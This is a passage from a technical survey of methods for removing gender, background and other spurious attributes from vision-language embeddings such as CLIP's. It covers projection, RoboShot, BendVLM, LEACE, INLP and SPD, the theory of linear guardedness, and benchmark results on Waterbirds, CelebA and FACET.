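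Projection doesn't guarantee the first aim either, because image and text directions for the same concept are often not parallel. Let $v$ be the average change in the image embedding when a portrait shows a man instead of a woman with the same hair. After projection, this swap changes the score of class $k$ by $v\cdot P_0w_k$ on average. That change is guaranteed to be zero only if $v$ lies in the span of the attribute prompts.

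Users sometimes want a protected attribute to affect the results, such as gender in a search for "a picture of a male nurse". *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang et al., 2024) suggests detecting such queries and leaving them unchanged.

Lian and colleagues leave part of the attribute in each embedding to preserve more of its other content. They minimise the larger of two quantities, the component that remains in the attribute subspace and the loss in similarity to the original embedding, which are equal at the minimum. A component of length 0.6 in the attribute subspace would be reduced to a length of about 0.13, whereas full projection would reduce it to zero.

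### RoboShot

Chuang's method requires someone to know which attribute causes the errors. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, use a language model to suggest the attribute instead. Their method, RoboShot, prompts the model for spurious differences between the classes, such as "water background" and "land background". It subtracts one text embedding from the other and projects the resulting direction out of the image embeddings. It also prompts the model for true differences, such as long and short beaks, and doubles each image embedding's component along those directions.

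The directions don't have to be exact. In the paper's example, a photo of a landbird on water has a water component of 0.7 and a landbird component of 0.3. Removing a direction that is mostly water but includes a little landbird leaves a water component of −0.02 and a landbird component of 0.22, which is enough to correct the prediction.

RoboShot raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 27.9% to 54.4% with ViT-B/32, and from 27.3% to 45.2% with ViT-L/14. With ViT-L/14, it also lowered average accuracy from 88.7% to 79.9%. It lowered the worst-group accuracy of ALIGN, another image-text model, from 50.3% to 41.0%.

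With ViT-B/32, projection accounted for most of the gain. It reached 50.4% on its own, while boosting alone reached 30.2%. On CelebA, projection alone did slightly better than the full method with both CLIP models. By the argument above, projecting the same directions out of the class prompt embeddings, without rescaling those embeddings, would have produced identical predictions.

The 54.4% came from ChatGPT's answers, while three weaker language models gave between 32.4% and 39.9%. The earlier result from naming the spurious attribute by hand is therefore not a fair measure of what an automatic method can achieve, because a user can't tell from the answers alone whether the model has found the right attribute.

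*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to write scene descriptions containing likely spurious correlations, then trains a projection on those descriptions. *SAGE* (2025) searches for better class prompts without naming the attribute. It reached 47.8% on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, compared with at most 39.6% for choosing prompts at random or averaging them.

### BendVLM

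The gender direction for nurses may differ from the one for babies, so Gerych and colleagues compute new directions for every query. For "a picture of a nurse", a language model writes versions with "male" and "female", and the method projects out the differences between these versions and the original query. It also projects out some general gender prompts.

The result can still be closer to pictures of one gender, because perpendicular text directions guarantee nothing about the images. A second step uses reference images labelled for gender. It selects the images of each gender that best match the query, averages their embeddings to get $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and looks for the nearest query embedding that is equally similar to both. For two groups, the published solution simplifies to

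$$z^*\propto z'-\frac{z'\cdot\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,\delta,\qquad \delta=\mu_1-\mu_2,$$

where $z'$ is the query after the first step. This is an orthogonal projection along an image-derived direction. BendVLM as a whole is nonlinear only because the directions depend on the query.

Projecting out gender reduces bias in image search. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) compares the share of each gender in CelebA search results with its share in the whole dataset. The divergence between the two was 0.114 without correction, 0.071 with plain projection, 0.059 with calibration and 0.019 with BendVLM. BendVLM had an advantage because it uses labelled images, which the other two methods do not.

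BendVLM's classification results were less favourable. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) tested it with ViT-L/14 and reported worst-group accuracy of 64.3% on Waterbirds and 70.9% on CelebA. Both are below Chuang's figures for calibrated projection, and the CelebA result is also below that of the uncorrected classifier.

One possible reason is that BendVLM corrects each class prompt separately. The blond-hair prompt becomes equally similar to blond men and blond women, but the dark-hair prompt may still be more similar to one of these groups. The margin between the two classes would then still depend on gender.

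Wu and Cai's own method edits the image instead of its embedding. It uses a segmentation model to find the bird or the hair, then alters the rest of the image until the altered part is equally similar to every class prompt. The method scored 71.6% on Waterbirds and 81.6% on CelebA, which suggests that some of the errors left by text-derived projections are avoidable.

### Do the gains hold up?

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, tested several methods with the same class prompts. They also introduced TIE, which shifts image embeddings instead of projecting them. For each background, TIE computes the average component of the images along the matching prompt embedding and subtracts that fixed amount from every image with that background. This preserves differences between images with the same background. TIE uses the true background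 labels, while a variant, TIE*, uses labels predicted by CLIP.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. The ideal-word vectors average each class prompt over the possible backgrounds or genders, following Trager and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 35.4% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| Calibrated projection | 58.6% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 69.1% |
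| RoboShot | 45.2% | 26.6% | 82.6% | 74.0% |
| Ideal words | 64.2% | 39.1% | 76.7% | 65.7% |
| TIE* (guessed labels) | 61.6% | 34.1% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| TIE (true labels) | 78.8% | 53.0% | 84.6% | 75.3% |

Calibrated projection again improved results on Waterbirds by a wide margin with both models, but its 6-point gain on CelebA with ResNet-50 did not recur. Averaging prompts over backgrounds did better on Waterbirds than any other method that used no labels with ViT-L/14, but it helped little with ResNet-50.

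Lu and colleagues argue that changing only the text can misalign it with the images. Such misalignment could affect the calibrated version, but it can't explain a failure of plain projection, because projecting the images instead of the text gives the same scores. They also suspect that text directions match image directions less well in ResNet-50, which would explain why TIE does worse there.

Comparisons between papers are less reliable than comparisons within one paper. For the uncorrected ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Chuang et al. report a worst-group accuracy of 45.3%, Lu et al. report 31.9%, and Adila et al. report 27.3%. These differences are as large as many of the claimed improvements, so a method's gain over its own baseline is more informative than its final score.

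Methods that work on the two standard datasets can also fail on others. On ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches often accompany benign lesions, Lu's team tested a version of CLIP trained on medical images. Calibrated projection lowered its worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 21.4%, while RoboShot raised it to 53.3%. On chest images of people with and without COVID-19, calibrated projection left worst-group accuracy unchanged at 44.8%, and RoboShot lowered it to 32.8%. A user therefore needs some images labelled for both class and attribute to check whether a correction has helped.

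## What it means to remove an attribute from an embedding

After projecting a text-derived gender direction out of image embeddings, a user can be certain only that every image now scores zero on that direction. This is the weakest of four conditions that people may have in mind when they speak of removing an attribute:

| Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Zero score along one direction | Reading the attribute from that direction |
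| Failure of one trained probe | Reading it with that probe, by the chosen measure |
| Linear guardedness | Any linear predictor with a lower expected loss than a constant guess |
| Statistical independence | Any predictor at all that does better than a constant guess |

### Meeting one condition and failing the next

In the earlier smile example, every portrait scores zero on the prompt direction after projection, but a new probe can still use the part of the smile-related change that lies outside this direction. An old probe might fail only because projection removed the direction it used, so a fair test requires training a new probe on the edited embeddings.

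A new probe can also fail while linear information remains. In a dataset of 90 men and 10 women, suppose one coordinate is 1 for 18 of the men and 9 of the women, and 0 for everyone else. Women make up only a third of the people with a 1, so a probe trained on this coordinate always predicts "man". Its accuracy is 90%, the same as guessing "man" without the coordinate, even though the coordinate has an AUROC of 0.85 for gender.

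*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defined linear guardedness by accuracy, so this coordinate would count as guarded. The stricter definition in the table comes from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). It requires that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, under any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss of an averaged prediction is never greater than the average loss of the individual predictions. Log loss and squared error are convex, but the error rate is not. In the example, predicting a 33% chance of "woman" when the coordinate is 1 and about 1% when it is 0 gives a lower log loss than predicting 10% for everyone, so the coordinate is not guarded under this definition.

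Two groups with equal means but different spreads meet this stricter condition and fail the last one. Suppose men have values of −1 and 1 on some coordinate, and women have −3 and 3, with both values equally common in each group. Both means are zero, so the best linear prediction of gender is a constant. But a nonlinear probe that uses the distance from zero classifies everyone correctly. Statistical independence would require the whole distribution of embeddings to be the same for men and women.

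Some linear scores can still predict an attribute after the embedding has been linearly guarded. Suppose one group always has the value 0, while the other has −1 three quarters of the time and 3 the rest of the time. The means are equal, but if the groups are the same size, a cut-off at −0.5 classifies 87.5% of people correctly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point about AUROC, which is 0.75 in this example, in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They add that a logistic probe fitted to its optimum on guarded data outputs a constant, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5. Such a probe will therefore always score at chance on the images used to fit the eraser, and this result is no evidence about new images.

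### The equal-means theorem

Belrose and colleagues proved that embeddings linearly guard an attribute exactly when all the attribute's groups have the same mean embedding.

Equal means are enough because the loss is convex. For any linear predictor $b+w\cdot x$, the average loss within a group is at least the loss of the group's average prediction, $b+w\cdot\mu$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean. If every group has the same mean, this average prediction is the same for all of them, so always guessing that value does at least as well as the original predictor.

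For the converse, consider two groups with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, where a share $p$ of the images has the attribute. The best constant guess is $p$. Starting from that guess with $w=0$, the gradient of the log loss with respect to $w$ is

$$-p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

If the means differ, moving $w$ slightly in the direction of $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss, so a linear predictor does better than the constant one. The covariance between the embedding and a 0/1 label is a positive multiple of $\mu_1-\mu_0$, so it is zero exactly when the means are equal. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on *LEACE*, describes this equivalence for two-valued attributes. Linear guardedness, equal means and zero covariance are therefore the same condition.

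For two groups, an eraser has to remove only one direction, $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$. For $k$ groups, the differences between means span at most $k-1$ directions.

### INLP, mean projection and LEACE

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) before anyone had proved this theorem. INLP trains a linear classifier for the attribute, then projects the classifier's weight vector out of the embeddings. This leaves them in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors it scores as zero. INLP repeats both steps until a new classifier does no better than chance. One round is usually not enough because the weights that best detect an attribute tend to differ from the difference of means.

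Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, project out $\delta$ itself. This mean projection needs one step for two groups, whereas INLP generally needed 10 to 15. However, a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its group, as in the cut-off example above. They also propose using the Tukey median, a centre point with many of the group's points on every side. It gives better guarantees about classification errors, but it takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, and making the medians equal does not make the means equal.

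A four-point example from *LEACE* shows how the methods differ. The first coordinate is a portrait's brightness, 1 or −1. The second is the brightness plus 1 if the person is smiling, and the brightness minus 1 if not. The means of the smiling and non-smiling groups are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so their difference is $\delta=(0,2)$. The best smile detector is $(-1,1)$, because subtracting the first coordinate from the second cancels the brightness.

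| Portrait | Original | INLP, one round | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, bright | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Unsmiling, bright | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Smiling, dim | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Unsmiling, dim | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

After one round of INLP, the smiling portraits still have a higher mean than the others, $(0.5,0.5)$ compared with $(-0.5,-0.5)$. A second round removes the direction $(1,1)$ and leaves nothing, so the brightness is also lost. Mean projection and LEACE both make the groups identical and keep the brightness, but the average squared change to the embeddings is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE. It is 3 for two rounds of INLP.

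LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. Among all maps that multiply the embedding by a matrix and add a constant vector, it achieves linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the embeddings and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. The matrix $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$ whitens the embeddings, giving them a variance of 1 in every direction, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened difference $W\delta$. LEACE thus finds the part of the whitened embedding that carries the attribute, converts it back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

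For two groups and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta .$$

The fraction measures the attribute with the detector $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and LEACE subtracts the result along the difference of means. In the example,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

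so the detector is proportional to $(-1,1)$. For the smiling bright portrait it gives $2-1=1$, and subtracting 1 from the second coordinate gives $(1,1)$. Mean projection uses $\delta$ both to measure and to subtract, so it also removes the brightness contained in the second coordinate. If the data already have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction, the two methods coincide, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

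LEACE can lengthen an embedding, as it does here when $(1,0)$ becomes $(1,1)$. CLIP users normally rescale embeddings to length 1, but rescaling after any of these edits can undo the guarantee. Suppose one group consists of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and every embedding in the other group is $(1,0)$, so both means are $(1,0)$. Rescaling moves the first group's mean to $(0.71,0)$ and leaves the other unchanged, so a linear probe can tell the groups apart again.

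Fitting LEACE requires labelled examples, but applying it to a new image does not. An eraser that uses each image's label can make a smaller edit by subtracting the difference between the group's mean and the overall mean, but it can also add information. If women have values of 0 and 1 and men have 0 and 2, a value of 0 could belong to either group. Subtracting each group's mean gives women −0.5 and 0.5 and men −1 and 1, so a nonlinear probe can now identify the gender from any value. Quirke and Belrose (2025) found in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* that some networks learned to exploit information that a label-dependent eraser had added.

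### How much a text-derived direction leaves behind

By the equal-means theorem, projecting out a text-derived direction guards an attribute only if it makes the image groups' means equal. As in the smile example, if the direction has a cosine of $c$ with $\delta$, the length that remains is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

an identity that *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) also uses for the damage that removing one feature does to another.

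How easily a probe can detect the remainder depends on how much the embeddings vary. For illustration, suppose that both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation in every direction, and that their means start two standard deviations apart:

| Cosine c | Share of the difference left | AUROC of the best linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.91 |
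| 0.5 | 87% | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.50 |

If the prompt contrast has a cosine of only 0.3 with $\delta$, projecting it out does almost nothing to stop a new probe. Removing one prompt contrast guarantees linear removal only if it is exactly parallel to $\delta$. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, which can make the outcome better or worse than in the table. For example, if the remaining 14% lies in a direction where the embeddings otherwise hardly vary, a probe may still separate the groups perfectly.

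Projecting out several prompt directions removes only the part of $\delta$ that lies in their span, so the guarantee holds only if all of $\delta$ lies in that span. The number of directions matters little unless the prompts are chosen so that their directions capture $\delta$. Eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space would remove only about 1% of the squared length of $\delta$.

More accurate prompts do not necessarily help. If the men in a collection of portraits are older than the women, $\delta$ includes a difference in age. Removing a text direction that perfectly represented only gender would leave the age difference in place, and a probe could use it to guess gender. In a collection where the ages match, removing the same direction might leave the probe nothing to use. Whether an attribute is guarded depends on the set of images as well as on the direction.

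### The information that independence costs

Statistical independence protects against every probe, so it is natural to ask what it costs. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) answers in bits. Let $X$ be the original embedding, $G$ the attribute and $Z$ the edited embedding, computed from $X$ alone. The entropy $H(X)$ measures the uncertainty about $X$, and the mutual information $I(Z;X)$ measures how much of it $Z$ resolves. If $Z$ is independent of $G$, then

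$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;X\mid G)\le H(X\mid G).$$

The edited embedding can keep at most the information that distinguishes images within the same group.

Suppose there are eight equally likely embeddings, four of women and four of men. Identifying one takes 3 bits, or 2 bits if the gender is known. An eraser can pair each woman's embedding with a man's and give both members of a pair the same output. The four possible outputs are equally likely for either gender, so the eraser keeps 2 bits and loses only the 1 bit that specifies gender.

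An eraser that always gives the same output for the same input can reach this limit only if the two groups' distributions are identical after relabeling their members. A randomized eraser can reach it for unequal groups too, although the paper states that this is impossible. For example, with four equally likely embeddings of women and two of men, the eraser can give each woman her own output and choose at random between two outputs for each man. All four outputs are then equally likely for both genders, and the eraser keeps 1.5 bits, which is the limit.

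The information loss looks small because measuring it in bits weights every distinction equally, whether or not anyone can use it. The eraser in the example may pair a smiling woman with a frowning man. It also doesn't account for the geometry of the space, so its outputs may not have meaningful cosine similarities with any prompt. The theory assumes a finite set of possible embeddings, each belonging to only one group, and the method needs their probabilities, which are hard to estimate for high-dimensional embeddings.

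*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reaches the same limit with a different method. The method trains one network to produce $Z$ and another to rebuild $X$ from $Z$ and the attribute. If the second network rebuilds $X$ perfectly and $Z$ is independent of the attribute, $Z$ keeps all the information it can. The proof assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of the attribute. But hair length, for example, is not independent of gender, so if $Z$ fully records hair length, it also reveals something about gender. If $Z$ is independent of gender, it can record only whether someone's hair is long for their gender.

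### Why linear maps cannot deliver independence

A linear map $P$ turns a group's covariance $\Sigma_g$ into $P\Sigma_gP^{\top}$. Suppose men's embeddings have covariance $I$ and women's have $4I$, twice the spread in every direction. If the mapped embeddings are independent of gender, the two groups' covariances must match, so $PP^{\top}=4PP^{\top}$. Only $P=0$ satisfies this, and it deletes the entire embedding.

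Quirke and Belrose proved the general version for probes that use squares and products of coordinates. Guarding against these probes requires equal covariances as well as equal means. Their label-free projection removes the directions where the covariances differ most, but some of the difference remains. More flexible probes can use other properties, such as skewness.

If the groups differ only in some directions, a linear map can remove the difference by deleting those directions, along with any other information they contain. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) train an orthogonal projection to make the groups' whole distributions match. They report that strong erasure often means removing a large subspace. On text embeddings of biographies, a 50-dimensional projection brought a nonlinear gender probe's accuracy close to chance, but it also lowered accuracy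 at predicting occupations from 80% to 54%.

Another approach maps the embeddings nonlinearly into a larger feature space, then applies linear erasure. If the features were $x$ and $x^2$, for example, this would equalise the means and variances. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this approach protects only against probes that are linear in those features. A probe that uses $x^3$ might still succeed. Akbari et al. instead train an encoder to minimise a measure of dependence that is zero only under full independence, though training on a finite sample can only approximate independence.

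Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear probe without destroying other content, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data was generated. An embedding could in principle store the attribute in encrypted form, which an erasure method could not feasibly find.

### Attributes that correlate with the class

Even if an embedding is fully independent of an attribute, someone who knows a second attribute may be able to recover the first. Suppose a set of portraits shows blond and dark-haired men and women, with all four combinations equally common, and the edited embedding records only whether a portrait shows either a blond woman or a dark-haired man. The embedding is independent of gender, but anyone who also knows the hair colour can work out the gender exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed a similar problem with linear guardedness,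 which can hold across a whole dataset even when gender can still be predicted among the nurses. They therefore trained each INLP classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

He and colleagues proved that the two aims conflict when the attribute correlates with the class. In their chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. A linear score that averages 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, with or without a tube, therefore averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest, so the embedding it is computed from does not linearly guard the tube. Guarding it means either giving up the linear signal for the diagnosis or letting the score depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The same conflict arises for blond hair and gender in CelebA, where few blond people are men.

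## Attribute subspaces estimated from labelled images, and the damage projection does

With labelled images, a user can directly compute the difference between the average embeddings of images of men and images of women, instead of assuming that the difference between text prompt embeddings points the same way. The removed subspace then fits how images of men and women differ in that collection, but it may fit other collections less well.

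### SFID overwrites coordinates

SFID (Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing), which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2024, edits individual coordinates. It trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict gender from the embeddings. It then replaces each of the 100 coordinates most important to the forest's predictions with a fixed value, its average over images that the forest classified with low confidence.

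Overwriting coordinates works well only if gender information is concentrated in particular coordinates. There is little reason to expect this from contrastive training, because rotating all image and text embeddings together leaves every cosine, and therefore the loss, unchanged. If the change from man to woman were spread evenly over 512 coordinates, overwriting 100 of them would leave 90% of its length.

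Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, tested SFID's assumptions with CLIP ViT-B/32 on the face photographs of FairFace. Of the 100 coordinates chosen for gender, 37 were also among the 100 for race and 31 among the 100 for age, so overwriting them disturbs those attributes too. The researchers call this severe entanglement, but two random sets of 100 would share about 20 coordinates, and the age and race sets shared exactly 20. The choice also depends on the dataset, since only 40 of the 100 gender coordinates were the same for FairFace and FACET, which contains photographs of people labelled with 52 occupations.

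### Subspace Projection Debiasing

Zhao's team propose Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), which uses INLP's repeated probes to remove whole directions instead of coordinates. SPD then adds back a neutral mean $m$, the average embedding of the images on which a random forest was least sure of the attribute. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the removed directions, the result is

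$$x''=x-UU^{\top}(x-m).$$

Every image ends up with the same component in the removed subspace, $UU^{\top}m$. A probe can't use this constant to distinguish images, but the constant adds a fixed amount to each class's score, which restores an offset between classes that projection alone deletes. With a ResNet-50 CLIP model, accuracy on FACET's occupations was 51.9% before any correction, 50.2% after projection alone and 51.4% with the neutral mean. The disparity between men and women was nearly the same with and without the neutral mean.

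The number of directions removed matters more. Removing the first gender direction hardly affected a new gender probe, which the researchers take as a sign that gender is spread over several directions. But projecting out the difference of means would have guarded gender against linear probes on the fitted images in one step. INLP takes more steps, and each extra step also removes other content.

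Removing five age directions lowered the accuracy of the race and gender probes by less than 2 points each. Removing ten lowered the gender probe's accuracy from 94.7% to 55.5% and the race probe's from 71.4% to 30.8%. In a search test with the ResNet-50 model, going from five directions to ten lowered the share of correct top results from 57.0% to 55.3% and did not make the results meaningfully more balanced. The team used five directions in all their main tests.

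### The 18.5% improvement

Those tests covered classification on FACET, image search with gender-neutral captions from Flickr30K, and image generation from prompts about 83 occupations. In the table, where lower values are fairer, the first two rows show results for CLIP ViT-B/32 and the others show results for the generator Stable Diffusion XL.

| Measure | No correction | SFID | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
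| Difference between men and women in predicted occupations | 11.60 | 10.15 | 9.94 |
| Gender skew in the top 100 search results | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| Wrong gender when the prompt states one (composite score) | 4.42 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| Share of the more common gender for neutral prompts | 83.3% | 81.6% | 78.7% |

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 18.5% across four fairness metrics, without explaining the calculation. That figure is hard to interpret, because averaging each metric over all the models tested gives an improvement of about 25% over the uncorrected models and about 4% over SFID, SPD's predecessor. SPD's lead over SFID is small. On occupations it is 0.21, while the standard deviation of SPD's own score is 0.76.

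SPD reduced the accuracy of a new gender probe a lot, while SFID barely reduced it. The lead is still small because the fairness measures depend only on how gender affects similarity to the prompts.

### Are attribute labels and trained networks necessary?

Lian and colleagues compared their closed-form method, which removes part of the attribute using only prompts, with methods that need labelled images. The methods that used labels were not systematically fairer. On FACET with CLIP ViT-L/14, SFID, one of the methods that need labels, slightly widened the average gap between men and women in how often the model recognised their occupation, from 8.9 to 9.3 points, whereas the closed-form method reduced it to 8.3. The researchers say the gap widened because SFID learned from labelled images of faces, while FACET shows whole people in varied scenes.

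They also found no systematic advantage in training an extra network to map the embeddings. Their closest comparison is between PRISM, which trains its projection, and PRISM-mini, which uses an ordinary orthogonal one. PRISM was slightly fairer on both classification datasets, and its F1 score on CelebA was 52.9%, compared with 50.4% for PRISM-mini. So training may help a particular method a little, even though trained methods as a group did no better.

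Third, they find that both images and text need treatment. The first column below shows gender skew in Flickr30K searches. The second shows the difference in CelebA hair-colour recognition between groups defined by gender and age, for the class where it is largest.

| Embeddings edited | Search skew | CelebA difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 45.0 |
| Images only | 13.4 | 41.7 |
| Text only | 13.3 | 41.1 |
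| Both | 11.8 | 40.1 |

Editing either side alone gave most of the benefit. Editing both probably helped further because the method removes the attribute only partially. If an edit leaves a quarter of the attribute component, editing one side leaves a quarter of the attribute's contribution to the score, and editing both leaves a sixteenth. Full projection of the same subspace gives the same dot products whether it is applied to one side or both, so the finding doesn't imply that full projection needs to be done twice.

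### Learning a linear map from class labels

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a method that finds the bias using class labels and images that break the usual pattern, without attribute labels or prompts. If two images from different classes have very similar embeddings, they probably share something unrelated to the class, such as a background.

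The team checked this on UrbanCars, a vehicle dataset in which both the background and a second object usually match the class. Of all 16 million pairs of training images from different classes, 18.1% shared a background or object, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs.

The method learns a matrix $W$ that pushes these pairs apart and pulls dissimilar pairs from the same class together. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between images $i$ and $j$ after the map, $\mathcal P$ the set of pairs to separate and $\mathcal Q$ the set to join, the loss is

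$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{\mathcal P}\max(0,\,s_{ij}-m_1)+\frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{\mathcal Q}\max(0,\,m_2-s_{ij}).$$

The margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ stop training from moving a pair further than necessary. $W$ can stretch and mix directions, so it is a general linear map and not an orthogonal projection.

The next table shows results on UrbanCars for linear classifiers trained on the corrected CLIP embeddings. The worst group is one where both the background and the object are unusual for the class.

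| Correction | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 81.2% |
| PRISM | 3.2% | 61.5% |
| PRISM, given the true attributes | 17.7% | 67.9% |
| PRISM-mini, given the true attributes | 21.0% | 76.6% |
| Learned map | 81.2% | 90.6% |

The prompt-based projections did worse than no correction, even when given the names of both spurious attributes. The text directions for the two attributes had a cosine of 0.58, and Mertia's team suggest that removing one left part of the other in place, and that the classifier then relied more on what remained. They also suspect the projections removed content needed to recognise the vehicles.

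The learned map needs some training images that break the usual pattern. If every image followed it, no two classes would share a background, and there would be no informative pairs to separate. On BFFHQ, a set of faces classified by age, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.0% to 95.9% as the share of pattern-breaking images rose from 0.5% to 5%. The map is also fitted to one classification task, and it can't replace an eraser because its loss doesn't require it to remove attribute information from the embeddings.

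### Prompts that state a gender

Projection can also remove information that a user asked for. In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 pictures for each prompt, such as "A photo of a female doctor", and had people label the gender shown. The original model always produced the stated gender. With the prompt-only projection of Chuang and colleagues applied to the text embeddings, it did so for 58% of the pictures meant to show women and 79% of those meant to show men, and some prompts for a female doctor produced pictures of men.

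After projection, 58% of the pictures showed women for prompts containing "female", and 21% did for prompts containing "male". These shares would have been equal if projection had removed gender completely, so it destroyed much of the gender stated in the prompt, but not all of it. For neutral prompts, projection only slightly reduced the imbalance between men and women, from 0.51 to 0.47.

### SwordBench

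In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compared 16 ways of finding a concept direction, using CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. Each method usually learned from 500 images with the concept and 500 without it. They then projected out the resulting direction and measured two damaging side effects on the image embeddings.

**Collateral damage** is the loss of accuracy on another task for images that lack the removed concept. On CelebA, the other task was recognising gender. For example, after "eyeglasses" is removed, a classifier should still recognise the gender of people without glasses.

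**Cross-concept robustness** measures whether a concept remains detectable after another is removed. For each concept, the researchers removed each of the others in turn and divided the lowest resulting AUROC by the original. A score of 1 means that no removal hurt detection.

Neither measure shows whether projection removed the target concept. To test this, the researchers used pairs of ImageNet images with and without a watermark that misleads the classifier. They measured the fraction of the accuracy lost to the watermark that was still missing after projection, so 0 means full recovery and 1 means no improvement. The last column below gives this fraction for one watermark, the other figures are averages over 39 CelebA concepts, and all results are for CLIP.

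| Source of the direction | AUROC | Robustness | Collateral damage (points) | Watermark effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| Selected SAE entries | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.87 | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Principal component of all images | 0.75 | 0.74 | 49.5 | 0.18 |
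| Principal component of pair differences | 0.63 | 0.61 | 33.9 | 0.00 |

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that seeks the widest margin between two groups. It and logistic regression detected concepts best, matching the nonlinear probes, and the support vector machine was also the most robust. But the sparse autoencoder method that combines 16 selected entries into one direction caused less collateral damage. With SigLIP, the damage was 0.03 points for this method and 0.32 for the support vector machine. On skin-lesion photographs, at least one autoencoder method beat the support vector machine with all three encoders, though the uncertainty was often larger than the difference. With DINOv2 on CelebA, the support vector machine did better than the 16-entry method, at 0.02 points compared with 0.42.

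These rankings favour directions that change little, because a projection that removed nothing would cause no collateral damage. The two methods with the least damage in the table also left most of the watermark's effect in place. The principal component of pair differences removed the effect completely, but it relied on exact pairs. With unmatched pictures it made the watermark's effect worse, and on CelebA, where the pairs were random, it mostly captured unrelated variation.

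The 17.6 points for the difference of means have a similar explanation. Nearly everyone with a moustache in CelebA is male, so the average difference between people with and without moustaches includes much of the difference between men and women. Linear guardedness requires removing this average difference, which harms gender recognition, so some of the damage is unavoidable when the erased concept correlates with the task.

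SwordBench tests only the removal of a single direction. Zaigrajew's team left out INLP because the number of rounds would need tuning for each concept. They left out LEACE because estimating the covariance takes more images than they had, so the results don't show how much damage either method does.

### Calibrated, partial and conditional removal

Researchers who defend projection argue that this damage comes from removing too much or from projecting in the wrong cases. Lian's team tested two of the remedies on the same measures, with SFID for comparison. The first four columns use CLIP ViT-L/14 and the last two use Stable Diffusion 2.1. All values are multiplied by 100.

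| Method | CelebA F1 | CelebA difference | Search recall | Search skew | Imbalance in generated images | Stated gender correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 45.0 | 91.0 | 20.3 | 47.9 | 75.4 |
| Full projection | 49.3 | 42.1 | 84.4 | 14.1 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| Calibrated projection | 50.1 | 42.4 | 85.3 | 14.3 | 41.5 | 56.6 |
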